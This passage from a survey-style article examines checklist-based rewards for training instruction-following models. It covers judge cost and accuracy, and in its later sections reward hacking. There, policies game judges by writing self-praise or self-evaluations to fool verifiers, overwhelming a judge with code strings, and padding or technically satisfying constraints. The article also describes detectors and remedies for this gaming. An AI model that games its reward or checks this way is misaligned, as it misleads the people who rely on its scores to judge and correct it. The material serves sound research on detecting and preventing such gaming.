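The paper reports a mean of 55.7 for the mix, but its three scores average 52.8. The row for the share of items is also odd, with a loss of 11 points on single requests and a gain of 13 on conversations, the reverse of what the other rewards would suggest. If someone swapped these two scores by mistake, the mean would still be 53.6.

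He et al. conclude that the stricter reward is better. They suggest that it pushes the policy to meet every item, as the benchmark requires, and that errors on single items make the share of items met a noisier reward.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (December 2025) compared the same two rewards in *Replay Failures as Successes* and found the opposite. They trained three smaller policies, with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and tested each on seven benchmarks. Rewarding the share of items met gave the better policy in 17 of the 21 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. All seven benchmarks counted only answers that met every constraint, so matching the reward to the benchmark's scoring rule does not guarantee a better result.

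The scarcity of perfect answers from weak policies does not seem to explain the disagreement. Under the strict reward, a policy learns nothing from an instruction when all its attempts fail. With six attempts, that happens for 53 percent of instructions if the policy meets every constraint 10 percent of the time, and for fewer than 2 percent if it does so 50 percent of the time. If this explained the disagreement, rewarding the share of items met should help weak policies most, but in Zhang and colleagues' results it helped the weakest policy no more than the strongest one. Both sides report single runs, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

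Zhang and colleagues proposed a third option, which keeps the all-or-nothing reward but creates more successes. The policy writes six answers to an instruction. The method picks two that failed, removes the broken constraints from the instruction, and adds each answer to the training data as a success under the shorter instruction. For example, the traditional-culture answer from the first section would fail the original request but succeed if the 12-word limit were removed. Since training uses both versions, the policy can learn which words in the instruction changed the result.

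This replay method beat the share-of-items reward in all 21 comparisons, by 3.2 points on average. Replaying failed answers at random accounted for 1.9 of those points. The other 1.3 came from choosing which failed answers to replay, with preference early in training for those the policy was uncertain about and later for those that met more of the constraints.

The improvement suggests that a single number discards useful information from the checklist. Two answers with a reward of 0.8 may have broken different constraints, and replay uses that difference. Replay also relies heavily on the judge finding every fault. Suppose each answer breaks two constraints, and the judge flags each broken constraint 80 percent of the time, independently of the other. In about a third of the answers that the judge fails, it will have missed one of the two faults. The shorter instruction would still contain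 the missed constraint, and the policy would learn that the faulty answer satisfies it. A false alarm does less harm, because it only deletes a constraint that the answer had met.

DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft constraints in both training and testing, so such errors could raise the published scores. They would not affect IFEval, which is scored by code, and replay beat the share-of-items reward on that benchmark by 0.5 to 4.5 points. On MulDimIF, the smallest policy's score rose from 35.8 to 84.9, but the gains on this benchmark deserve less weight because some of the training data came from the same source.

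### Writing the checklist before the answer

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, the policy also sees a checklist, which it writes before answering. The distilled 8-billion-parameter verifier then checks the answer against a reference checklist, the policy's own, or both. The verifier agreed with its dataset's labels 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for the same model without the training. Its training examples came from the same dataset, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on other kinds of answers.

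The scores below are averages over IFEval, IFBench and InFoBench for a policy trained from Qwen3-8B-Base:

| What the policy writes first | Checklist used for the reward | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | reference | 51.2 | 53.9 |
| Free reasoning | reference | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Its own checklist | reference | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| Its own checklist | its own | 53.2 | 57.2 |
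| Its own checklist | both | 53.2 | 57.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.87 points compares the last row with free reasoning, and the two differ in both what the policy writes and how the verifier scores it. When both policies were trained with the reference checklist as the reward, the one that wrote a checklist first scored 2.8 points higher. About 1.3 points of that gap existed before reinforcement learning.

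The policy scored only on its own checklist did slightly better than the one scored on the reference checklist. But when Qwen3-8B used the first policy's checklists to judge answers on RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 68.1 percent, compared with 71.3 percent with checklists from the untrained base model and 74.6 percent with those from the policy trained on reference checklists. The first policy apparently became better at satisfying its own checklists but not at identifying what a good answer needs.

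The reference-checklist reward lowered scores on IFBench, the hardest of the three tests for these policies, in four of six runs. The largest drop, from 22.8 to 17.4 percent, was in a 4-billion-parameter policy that wrote its own checklist first. The same policy improved by 6 points on IFEval, so testing it only on IFEval would not have revealed the drop.

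## Measured cost in time, calls and money

For the DPO runs with IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each of 18,500 instructions, giving 185,000 answers to judge. Checking an answer against its whole checklist in one prompt takes 185,000 calls in total. Checking each item separately takes 925,000 calls if each instruction has five constraints. Writing the checklists adds only 18,500 calls, because all 10 answers to an instruction share one list.

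GRPO needs even more judging. Each step had 32 instructions with 32 answers each, so 300 steps produce about 307,000 answers. Judging them takes about 307,000 calls if each call covers a whole checklist, or 1.5 million if each item gets its own call. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), a study of how to combine rubric verdicts into a reward, puts up to four items in each call, so a five-item checklist takes two calls.

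### Why the bill grows more slowly than the number of calls

Part of the text in a call is the same for every item: the judge's instructions, the user's request and the answer. Item-by-item prompting pays for this shared text once per item. The judge's explanations and verdicts cost about the same either way, because it has to write one for each item in both modes. Let S be the number of shared input tokens, c the output tokens per item, n the number of items, and w the price of an output token relative to an input token. Leaving out the short text of the items themselves, the costs are:

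item by item = n × (S + w × c)

whole checklist = S + n × w × c

With 1,000 shared tokens, 200 output tokens per item, five items and output priced at six times input, the ratios are:

| Measure | Item by item | Whole checklist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Tokens | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3.0 |
| Cost, in input tokens | 11,000 | 7,000 | 1.6 |

Rao and Callison-Burch measured a similar pattern in September 2026. Their three language models gave verdicts on 5,003 items, first one at a time and then in 1,021 whole-rubric calls:

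| Judge | Ratio of calls | Ratio of tokens | Cost, item by item | Cost, whole rubric | Ratio of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.9 | 2.9 | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.9 | 2.4 | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.9 | 2.3 | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 |

Whole-rubric calls cut the input by about two thirds, but they cut the output, which includes the judge's reasoning, by only 29 to 34 percent. Output made up more than half of every judge's bill. DeepSeek's ratio is low partly because of how a reseller distributed the calls among providers. At list prices it would have been 1.56.

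Some providers also narrow the gap by charging less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same opening. Without this discount, separate calls to Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as whole-rubric calls. The discount covered little more than the standard instructions, because each prompt gave the criterion before the answer. Putting the answer first could probably save more, since all the calls about one answer would then begin with the same text.

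Judging each criterion in a separate call increases tokens almost as much as calls when the output is short and the text repeated in every call is long. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a reward for open-ended writing in which a judge compares answers in pairs. Judging each criterion separately took 112 calls per group of answers and 2.00 billion tokens over the training run, while judging all the criteria together took 28 calls and 0.52 billion tokens. Each call used about 2,400 tokens in both cases, which suggests that the repeated text made up most of it. Separate judging used 1.48 billion more tokens and raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.79 points.

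### What the cheaper mode costs in accuracy

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared the accuracy of the two modes for each judge on nine sets of human-rated texts, for a total of 27 comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, only two differences were significant. Both favoured the whole rubric on essays by learners of English, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. The whole rubric was about 5 points less accurate in two other comparisons, one for Luna and one for Gemini, but these differences were significant only before the correction.

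Although the modes were similarly accurate, Luna's verdict differed between them on 24.3 percent of items, compared with 13.8 percent when the same whole-rubric call was repeated on a sample. The mode therefore changes some verdicts, but except on the essays, there is no clear sign that it makes them better or worse.

The other eight sets contain chemistry answers, health advice, general assistant replies, explanations for lay readers and four kinds of dialogue. None tests instruction following, so the result may not hold for word limits or formats. All three judges also reasoned before answering. The earlier comparisons found a real loss when judges that do not reason first used whole checklists. Pan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reliability and efficiency.

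A developer can also save calls by checking answers against fewer criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained a network to predict from a criterion's text how difficult it is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. Their method uses these predictions to choose the most informative criteria for the judge. A policy trained with half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO with all of them, on mainly medical and scientific tests.

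Their method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. That is plausible for a medical answer, where a reply that covers one important point often covers others, but less plausible for separate constraints, because one can infer little about an answer's word count from its tone.

### IF-CRITIC's running time

Wen and colleagues report how long each reward took relative to IF-CRITIC. For DPO, they timed only the calculation of rewards, and for GRPO the average training step:

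| Reward | DPO rewards, Qwen | DPO rewards, Llama | GRPO step, Qwen | GRPO step, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC (14B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QwQ-32B | 13.4 | 12.8 | 3.08 | 3.10 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 1.33 |

QwQ-32B has about 2.3 times as many parameters as IF-CRITIC, so each token needs roughly 2.3 times as much computation. The remaining factor of nearly 6 in running time must come mainly from longer reasoning, more calls or less efficient serving, but the timings don't show how much each contributes.

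The gap is much smaller for a GRPO step because the policy must also generate its answers and then update its weights, and a faster critic speeds up neither. Suppose that reward calculation fills a share f of an IF-CRITIC step, that the ratio of 13.4 also holds during GRPO, and that everything else takes the same time with either judge. Then:

13.4 × f + (1 − f) = 3.08, so f = 2.08 / 12.4 = 0.17

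On these assumptions, judging takes about 17 percent of a step with IF-CRITIC and 73 percent with QwQ-32B. Replacing QwQ-32B with IF-CRITIC removes most of the delay, but even an instant judge could shorten the IF-CRITIC step by only about 17 percent. Other small judges gave similar results. Xie and colleagues' probes reduced judging time far more than total run time, and TinyJudge's specialists added little training time.

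A fast judge can still slow down training. Skywork calculated rewards in 21 percent less time than IF-CRITIC, but GRPO steps took longer with Skywork because the policies trained on its rewards wrote much longer answers.

### Hardware and the cost of the training data

Wen and colleagues ran GRPO on 24 Nvidia H800 GPUs, using eight to train the policy and 16 to run the critic or reward model. Judging therefore took up two-thirds of the GPUs, though it may have accounted for only a sixth of the time in each step.

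If the 17 percent estimate is right and the critic's speed rises in proportion to its number of processors, giving it eight processors instead of 16 would make each step about 17 percent longer but reduce the run's total processor-hours by about 22 percent. Relative step times alone don't measure this saving.

Collecting the critiques that trained IF-CRITIC cost about $4,000 in fees to model providers, which covers about 550,000 critiques from DeepSeek-R1 at no more than 0.7 cents each. At that rate, having DeepSeek-R1 judge all 185,000 answers for one DPO run would cost about $1,350, so $4,000 would pay for the judging in about three such runs. Developers must also pay to train the critic and for the processors that serve it, so IF-CRITIC breaks even only after more runs than that.

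Newer commercial judges can be much cheaper. The 925,000 verdicts for one DPO run would cost about $190 with Luna and $2,100 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the cost per verdict that Rao and Callison-Burch measured with whole rubrics. These figures are rough because the cost varies with answer length, but they suggest that training a critic may no longer save money for a developer who plans only one or two runs. The stronger reasons to train one would then be accuracy on the developer's own constraints and freedom from providers' limits on calls.

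### Judges that write no text

The cheapest judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study are decision models, which are classifiers that write no text. An October revision of the study added Decider, Perplexity's open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. TypeSafe's Jev, also a decision model, judged all nine sets for about 6 cents in 29 seconds. With item-by-item prompting, the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long.

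Jev was significantly more accurate than a language model in four of the 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. Three of its four leads were on the two sets whose criteria are marked as met or not met, which most resemble a checklist. Decider led in eight comparisons and trailed in five. Rao and Callison-Burch say neither vendor gave them an incentive, which makes these figures more credible than a vendor's own.

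As with Jev, the language models made many of the same mistakes as Decider. They gave the same wrong answer in 86.5 percent of their verdicts on Decider's most confident errors, compared with 47.9 percent expected by chance.

Passing only the uncertain verdicts to a language model adds little accuracy, but it can save money. When Jev judged first, matching the best language model cost less than half that model's price on seven of the nine sets if each call covered one item, but on only four if each call covered the whole rubric. Whole-rubric calls save less because a single uncertain item triggers a call for the whole rubric. On one set of dialogue replies, Jev sent 38 percent of the verdicts to the language model, but 82 percent of the replies had at least one of these verdicts.

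Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, present another judge that generates no text. It converts the answer and its criterion into one list of numbers, and each possible rating, such as "met" or "not met", into another. The rating whose numbers are most similar to the answer's gets the highest probability. RubriX can store the numbers for the ratings and reuse them, so long descriptions of the ratings do not slow it down. The table gives the time per judgement for a scale with five ratings, in milliseconds:

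| Judge | 10 tokens per rating | 3,000 tokens per rating |
|---|---|---|
| RubriX (8B) | about 28 | about 28 |
| Jev | 44 | 211 |
| Qwen3-8B, first token only | 32 | 516 |

RubriX is 18.8 times as fast as Qwen3-8B when the rating descriptions are very long, but barely faster when they are short, and a met-or-not-met checklist needs only short ones. RubriX must also process the answer again for each criterion, so five criteria take five passes.

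Paramasivam and Rajkumar work for CobuildX, the company that developed RubriX, and they made all these measurements themselves. They timed RubriX and Qwen3-8B on their own processor, one request at a time. They called Jev over the internet and subtracted an estimated 233 milliseconds of network time. Jev's figures are approximate because this estimate is larger than the time left after subtracting it. The weights of RubriX are public, so others can repeat the tests.

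RubriX chose the correct rating in 75.4 percent of cases on new rubrics from the same sources as its training data, compared with 57.1 percent for Jev and 49.8 percent for Qwen3-8B. Jev was more accurate than RubriX on six of eight sets with human labels from other sources. It led by 14.1 points on checklist items for legal answers, the set closest in form to constraint checking. On instruction-following tasks, RubriX's scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, compared with 0.56 and 0.55 for the other two judges. RubriX therefore looks like a poor choice for checking constraints unless a developer can fine-tune it on similar data.

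### What is lost without an explanation

DPO and GRPO use only the reward, so a policy can learn from verdicts that come without reasons. The developer loses more, because a "not met" for the word limit could mean that the judge found a point with 14 words or that it counted a heading by mistake. The developer also cannot run Wen and colleagues' check for contradictions between explanation and verdict. A model that revises its own answers would be told which constraint it broke but not where.

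Leaving out the explanation can also make an untrained judge less accurate. Pan and colleagues suggest that writing the reasons first helps because it ties the verdict to evidence in the answer. Trained judges, such as Xie and colleagues' probes, can do well without writing reasons.

Explanations are also imperfect records, since judges often reach the same verdict while citing different word counts. Probabilities can partly replace explanations, because a developer can review the least certain verdicts first. Jev's errors were concentrated among its less confident verdicts on six of the seven sets with graded scales, but on the learner essays its confidence did not indicate which verdicts were wrong. Reviewing uncertain verdicts also misses confident mistakes, which a developer could look for by having a critic such as IF-CRITIC explain its verdicts on a random sample of answers. Doing this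 for one percent of the answers in a 300-step GRPO run would take about 3,000 calls.

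## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the critic

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers a policy wrote before training. Training then increases the share of answers that the judge passes, including those it passes by mistake.

Suppose that 20 percent of an untrained policy's answers meet a certain constraint and the judge passes all of them. The judge also passes a tenth of the answers that break the constraint. If training makes all passed answers more common in the same proportion, the mix changes as follows:

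| Stage | Meets it, passed | Breaks it, passed | Breaks it, flagged | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 8% | 72% | 92% |
| Judge passes 60% of answers | 43% | 17% | 40% | 83% |
| Judge passes every answer | 71% | 29% | 0% | 71% |

The judge does not change during training, but its accuracy falls by 21 points, and by the end it catches no faults. The policy still improves, meeting the constraint 71 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, although judging by the reward alone, the figure would be 100 percent. The outcome is worse if the policy can learn to fool the judge more easily than it can learn to meet the constraint, because mistaken passes then increase faster than deserved ones.

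Reward hacking means raising the reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. With a checklist, this can happen when the judge passes an item that the answer does not meet. It can also happen when the judge is right about every item but the checklist omits something that matters, which a more accurate judge would not fix.

### Training against a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own weighted checklist. For each subject, they trained one model with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and another with rewards from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges checked the whole checklist in one call. A panel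 of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the trained models' answers against the same checklists during training, but these scores did not count towards the reward.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 reserved questions per subject. They looked at newly credited items, which the training judge passed at this test but had failed at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

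exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited items

If the training judge newly passes 20 equally weighted items and all three panel judges reject eight of them, the rate is 40 percent.

The table compares this rate with the judges' errors before training, which Mahmoud and colleagues measured against the panel's majority vote. Their false-positive and false-negative figures are shares of all criteria, since these and the agreement rate add up to 100 percent. For science, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 75.8 percent of criteria, wrongly passed 19.8 percent and wrongly failed 4.4 percent. The two middle columns are estimates that assume the untrained policy met about 30 percent of the criteria, which is close to the panel's scores.

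| Training judge and subject | Wrongly passed, share of all items | Share of unmet items passed | Share of passes that are wrong | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 15% | 31% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 28% | 44% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 7% | 15% | 15–21%, no rise |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 8% | 17% | 19–28%, no rise |

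By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected most of the new credit. The rejection rate also rose by about 25 points when the researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem affects larger policies too.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. However, about 15 to 17 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's passes were probably wrong before any training, so much of its exploitation rate may be ordinary error that the policy did not increase. The rise in the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of hacking than the level of the rate under either judge.

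The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers judged by medical and science experts, the panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the supposedly stronger panel was no better. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, but it gave about seven times as many undeserved credits in training.

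HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians, provided a further check. GPT-4.1 graded the answers:

| Training judge | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost about a fifth of its earlier gain after step 200 (the paper reports a quarter). It still finished well above its starting score, and its final gain was about 60 percent of the gain from training with GPT-OSS-120B. Each result comes from a single training run.

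### How judges credit items that an answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 described why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The examples in the table are invented to show how the same mistakes would look in instruction following:

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
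| The answer meets only part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Apologise for the delay and offer a refund" passes with an apology alone |
| The judge infers something that the answer never states | 34.6% | "Say that the sale ends on Friday" passes because the answer tells readers to hurry |
| The judge accepts something related but less specific | 29.4% | "Write this as a legal notice" passes because the answer is a formal letter |

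Explicit instructions often combine requirements. "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words" sets a count and a length limit, and a judge that sees ten titles may pass the item without checking their length. The policy then gets no extra reward for meeting the limit, which is the harder requirement. Suppose another instruction asks for an apology and a refund offer, and nine in ten answers apologize but only three in ten offer the refund. A judge that accepts the apology alone gives nine in ten answers full credit, so training does little to make refund offers more common.

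The grading prompt instructed the judge to pass an item only if the answer met all of it, but the judge still made these mistakes. Giving each requirement its own item is more dependable, though each item must still make sense by itself.

The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was similar for both judges. As in the calculation above, the policy seems mostly to have triggered more of the errors the judge was already making. The same models classified all the cases, so their biases may have made the mix look more stable than it was. If the pattern is real, developers can look for a judge's likely weak points before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which known flaws a policy exploits under a given judge, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

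Policies can also find tricks that a developer would be unlikely to test for. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a policy that learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. These strings overwhelmed the judge that ran the soft checks, and it passed answers that should have failed. Adding a general style check stopped the exploit.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete checklist

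To find out whether checklist gains made the answers better overall, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. When the three panel judges used the checklist, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

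| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The checklists explain part of this split. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, answers met more of the "contains" items (42.5 percent, up from 27.6) but slightly fewer of the "avoids" items (49.6 percent, down from 51.6). They also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a more balanced checklist would prevent the decline.

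The prompt for judging without a checklist also somewhat favoured the original model. It listed conciseness as a quality to rate and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. No people compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, whose checklists give more weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the main set.

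Constraint checklists differ from these medical ones. They are shorter, the policy is given the constraints in the request, and some of them limit length, which penalizes padding. But they mostly check the form of an answer, so they can fail to measure its usefulness at all.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with IFBench, a benchmark of ordinary requests with added constraints that code can check. Asked to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Three judge models rated that reply 2.00 out of 10 as an answer to the request, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the constraint.

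Yoon and colleagues then trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the share of constraints met as the reward. On average, the IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of how well the answers served the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96. A program checked all the constraints for the reward, so misreadings by a language-model judge at that step cannot explain the fall. The trained policies also beat their starting models on only 14 of 45 measures from three checklist benchmarks. Similarly, when VerIF's reward ignored soft constraints, the trained policy did worse on CFBench than before training.

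Their remedy, CALIF, uses the starting model to estimate whether an answer still fits the request. It calculates the average log-probability per token of the answer, given the request without its constraints. Two answers that the starting model wrote before training set the limits. One answered the request with its constraints and provides the lower limit, and the other answered the request alone and provides the upper limit. The reward is then:

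- the share of constraints met, if the answer's value is below the lower limit
- the share of constraints met plus 0.1, if the value is between the limits and the answer meets at least one constraint
- zero, if the value is above the upper limit

The upper limit is necessary because repetitive text is easy to predict. When the researchers rewarded high probability without a limit, the policy began to repeat phrases.

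With CALIF, the quality rating stayed at 4.59, and the policies beat their starting models on 40 of the 45 measures. The IFBench score rose only to 34.64, a gain less than half as large as with the plain reward. Some of the plain reward's extra gain came from replies like the five numbers, but the averages do not show how much. A simpler option for a developer who already uses a language-model judge is to add an item on whether the reply answers the question. That item needs substantial weight, because under equal weights a reply that ignores the question loses only one item's share of the reward.

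### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this visible by adding a bias of their own. Their test bed, CHERRL, dates from June 2026 and uses this reward:

training reward = checklist score + 0.5 × b

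Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were favoured words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. The checklist score, recorded separately, shows whether the answers are really improving.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. Four runs used VerInstruct, the instruction-following data from VerIF, and four used HealthBench. They defined the start of hacking as the step by which the training reward had diverged from the checklist score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Because this step depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The table also gives each policy's final score on the benchmark closest to its training data, which is IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others.

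| Training data | Planted bias | Start of hacking | Odds ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | – | 33.3 (31.7 before training) |
| VerInstruct | favoured words | step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | fixed layout | step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | none | – | – | 47.4 (42.8 before training) |
| HealthBench | warm tone | step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
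| HealthBench | favoured words | step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

All three instruction-following policies that hacked the judge ended 4.4 to 8.0 points below the untrained model, which is direct evidence that an error in the judge can damage instruction following. However, the planted bias was large, worth half of a perfect checklist score, and real biases are probably smaller and mixed together. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, reducing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed the start of hacking from step 91 to step 133 but did not prevent it.

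The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers that contained it. The pattern does not hold across the two datasets, since the run with the highest ratio, 1.09, was only the third to start hacking. Six runs are too few to confirm the explanation.

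The remaining two runs, with a warm tone on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench, showed no hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks, so it almost never received the bonus and could not learn to seek it.

Some of the planted habits also appear when nobody plants them. For example, He and colleagues, who created AdvancedIF, saw policies write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier, and added checklist items against this behaviour. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) measures similar exploits with "trip wires", instructions that test for known tricks, such as copying a placeholder for a blog title when the request calls for a real one. The hack rate is the share of trip wires on which the policy shows at least one of these tricks. The results never enter the reward, so training does not reward the policy for avoiding detection.

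Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It is given the requests, answers, checklists and total rewards, but not the separate checklist score. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what changed, and then narrows down when the change began. Using Qwen3.5-plus, it found hacking in all six affected runs for about 5 cents per run, and its estimates of the start were off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general programming agent, was off by 33 steps on average with the same model. A simpler monitor that judged a fixed sample of answers found hacking in only three runs.

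These figures overstate how well the agent would work as an alarm. It searched complete logs after training had ended, when late answers made the planted habit obvious. The comparison also left out the two runs without hacking, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. When the agent ran on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B instead, it dated the self-praise on HealthBench almost exactly but misidentified it as a formatting template.

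### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Checking a policy with three leading models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. At each test, the policy writes ten answers to every question with the checklist in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the checklist:

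gap = average of [log p(answer given the question) − log p(answer given the question and checklist)]

The average is per token. The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable given the checklist used to produce them. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the checklist. The developer stops training when the gap stops shrinking.

The method depends on the policy writing much better answers when it can see the checklist. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained policy's answers 0.75 with the checklist and 0.25 without it. Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

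Stopping at the signal's peak helped only slightly in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini. Across three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen this way scored at most 0.13 percent below the best panel score, while the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 percent below it. The signal also cannot be used to detect an incomplete checklist. With GPT-OSS-120B, the signal kept improving until the end of training, although judges without a checklist preferred the original model.

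The signal would probably be even less useful for explicit constraints. If the request already says "at most 12 words", adding the checklist to the policy's prompt gives it little new information. The gap would therefore start near zero, however well the policy followed the constraint. Nobody has reported a test of the signal on such tasks.

### Changing the checklist at every step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) leaves a random part of the checklist out of the reward at every training step to make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit. At least three items remain, and all answers to the same question are scored on the same items, so their rewards stay comparable.

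Suppose each item has an even chance of being left out. An answer that leads its group because of one item then loses its whole lead half the time, while an answer that leads on four items loses it only about 6 percent of the time. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvement more reliably than a trick that satisfies a single item. Yang and colleagues treat this argument as an intuition that their experiments do not prove.

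They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy on questions from other sources, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropout | Late score, 50% dropout |
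|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Without dropout, the science scores collapsed after an early peak, even though GPT-4o-mini's scores stayed high. Late in training, every answer from the 8-billion-parameter science policy reached the maximum length, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. Keeping that policy's best checkpoint would have preserved about ten more points than 50 percent dropout did. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot afford a strong judge to find the best checkpoint.

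The smaller differences may be noise. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50 percent dropout and got late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The second is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The gains of 5 to 7 points in science are more convincing, but they come from single runs.

Medical and science checklists often state the same requirement in several ways. If dropout removes one version, another can keep rewarding the same trick. When each of two such items has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested Block Dropout, a variant that groups items with similar wording and removes them together. It raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the published comparison. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, compares the later run of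 each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

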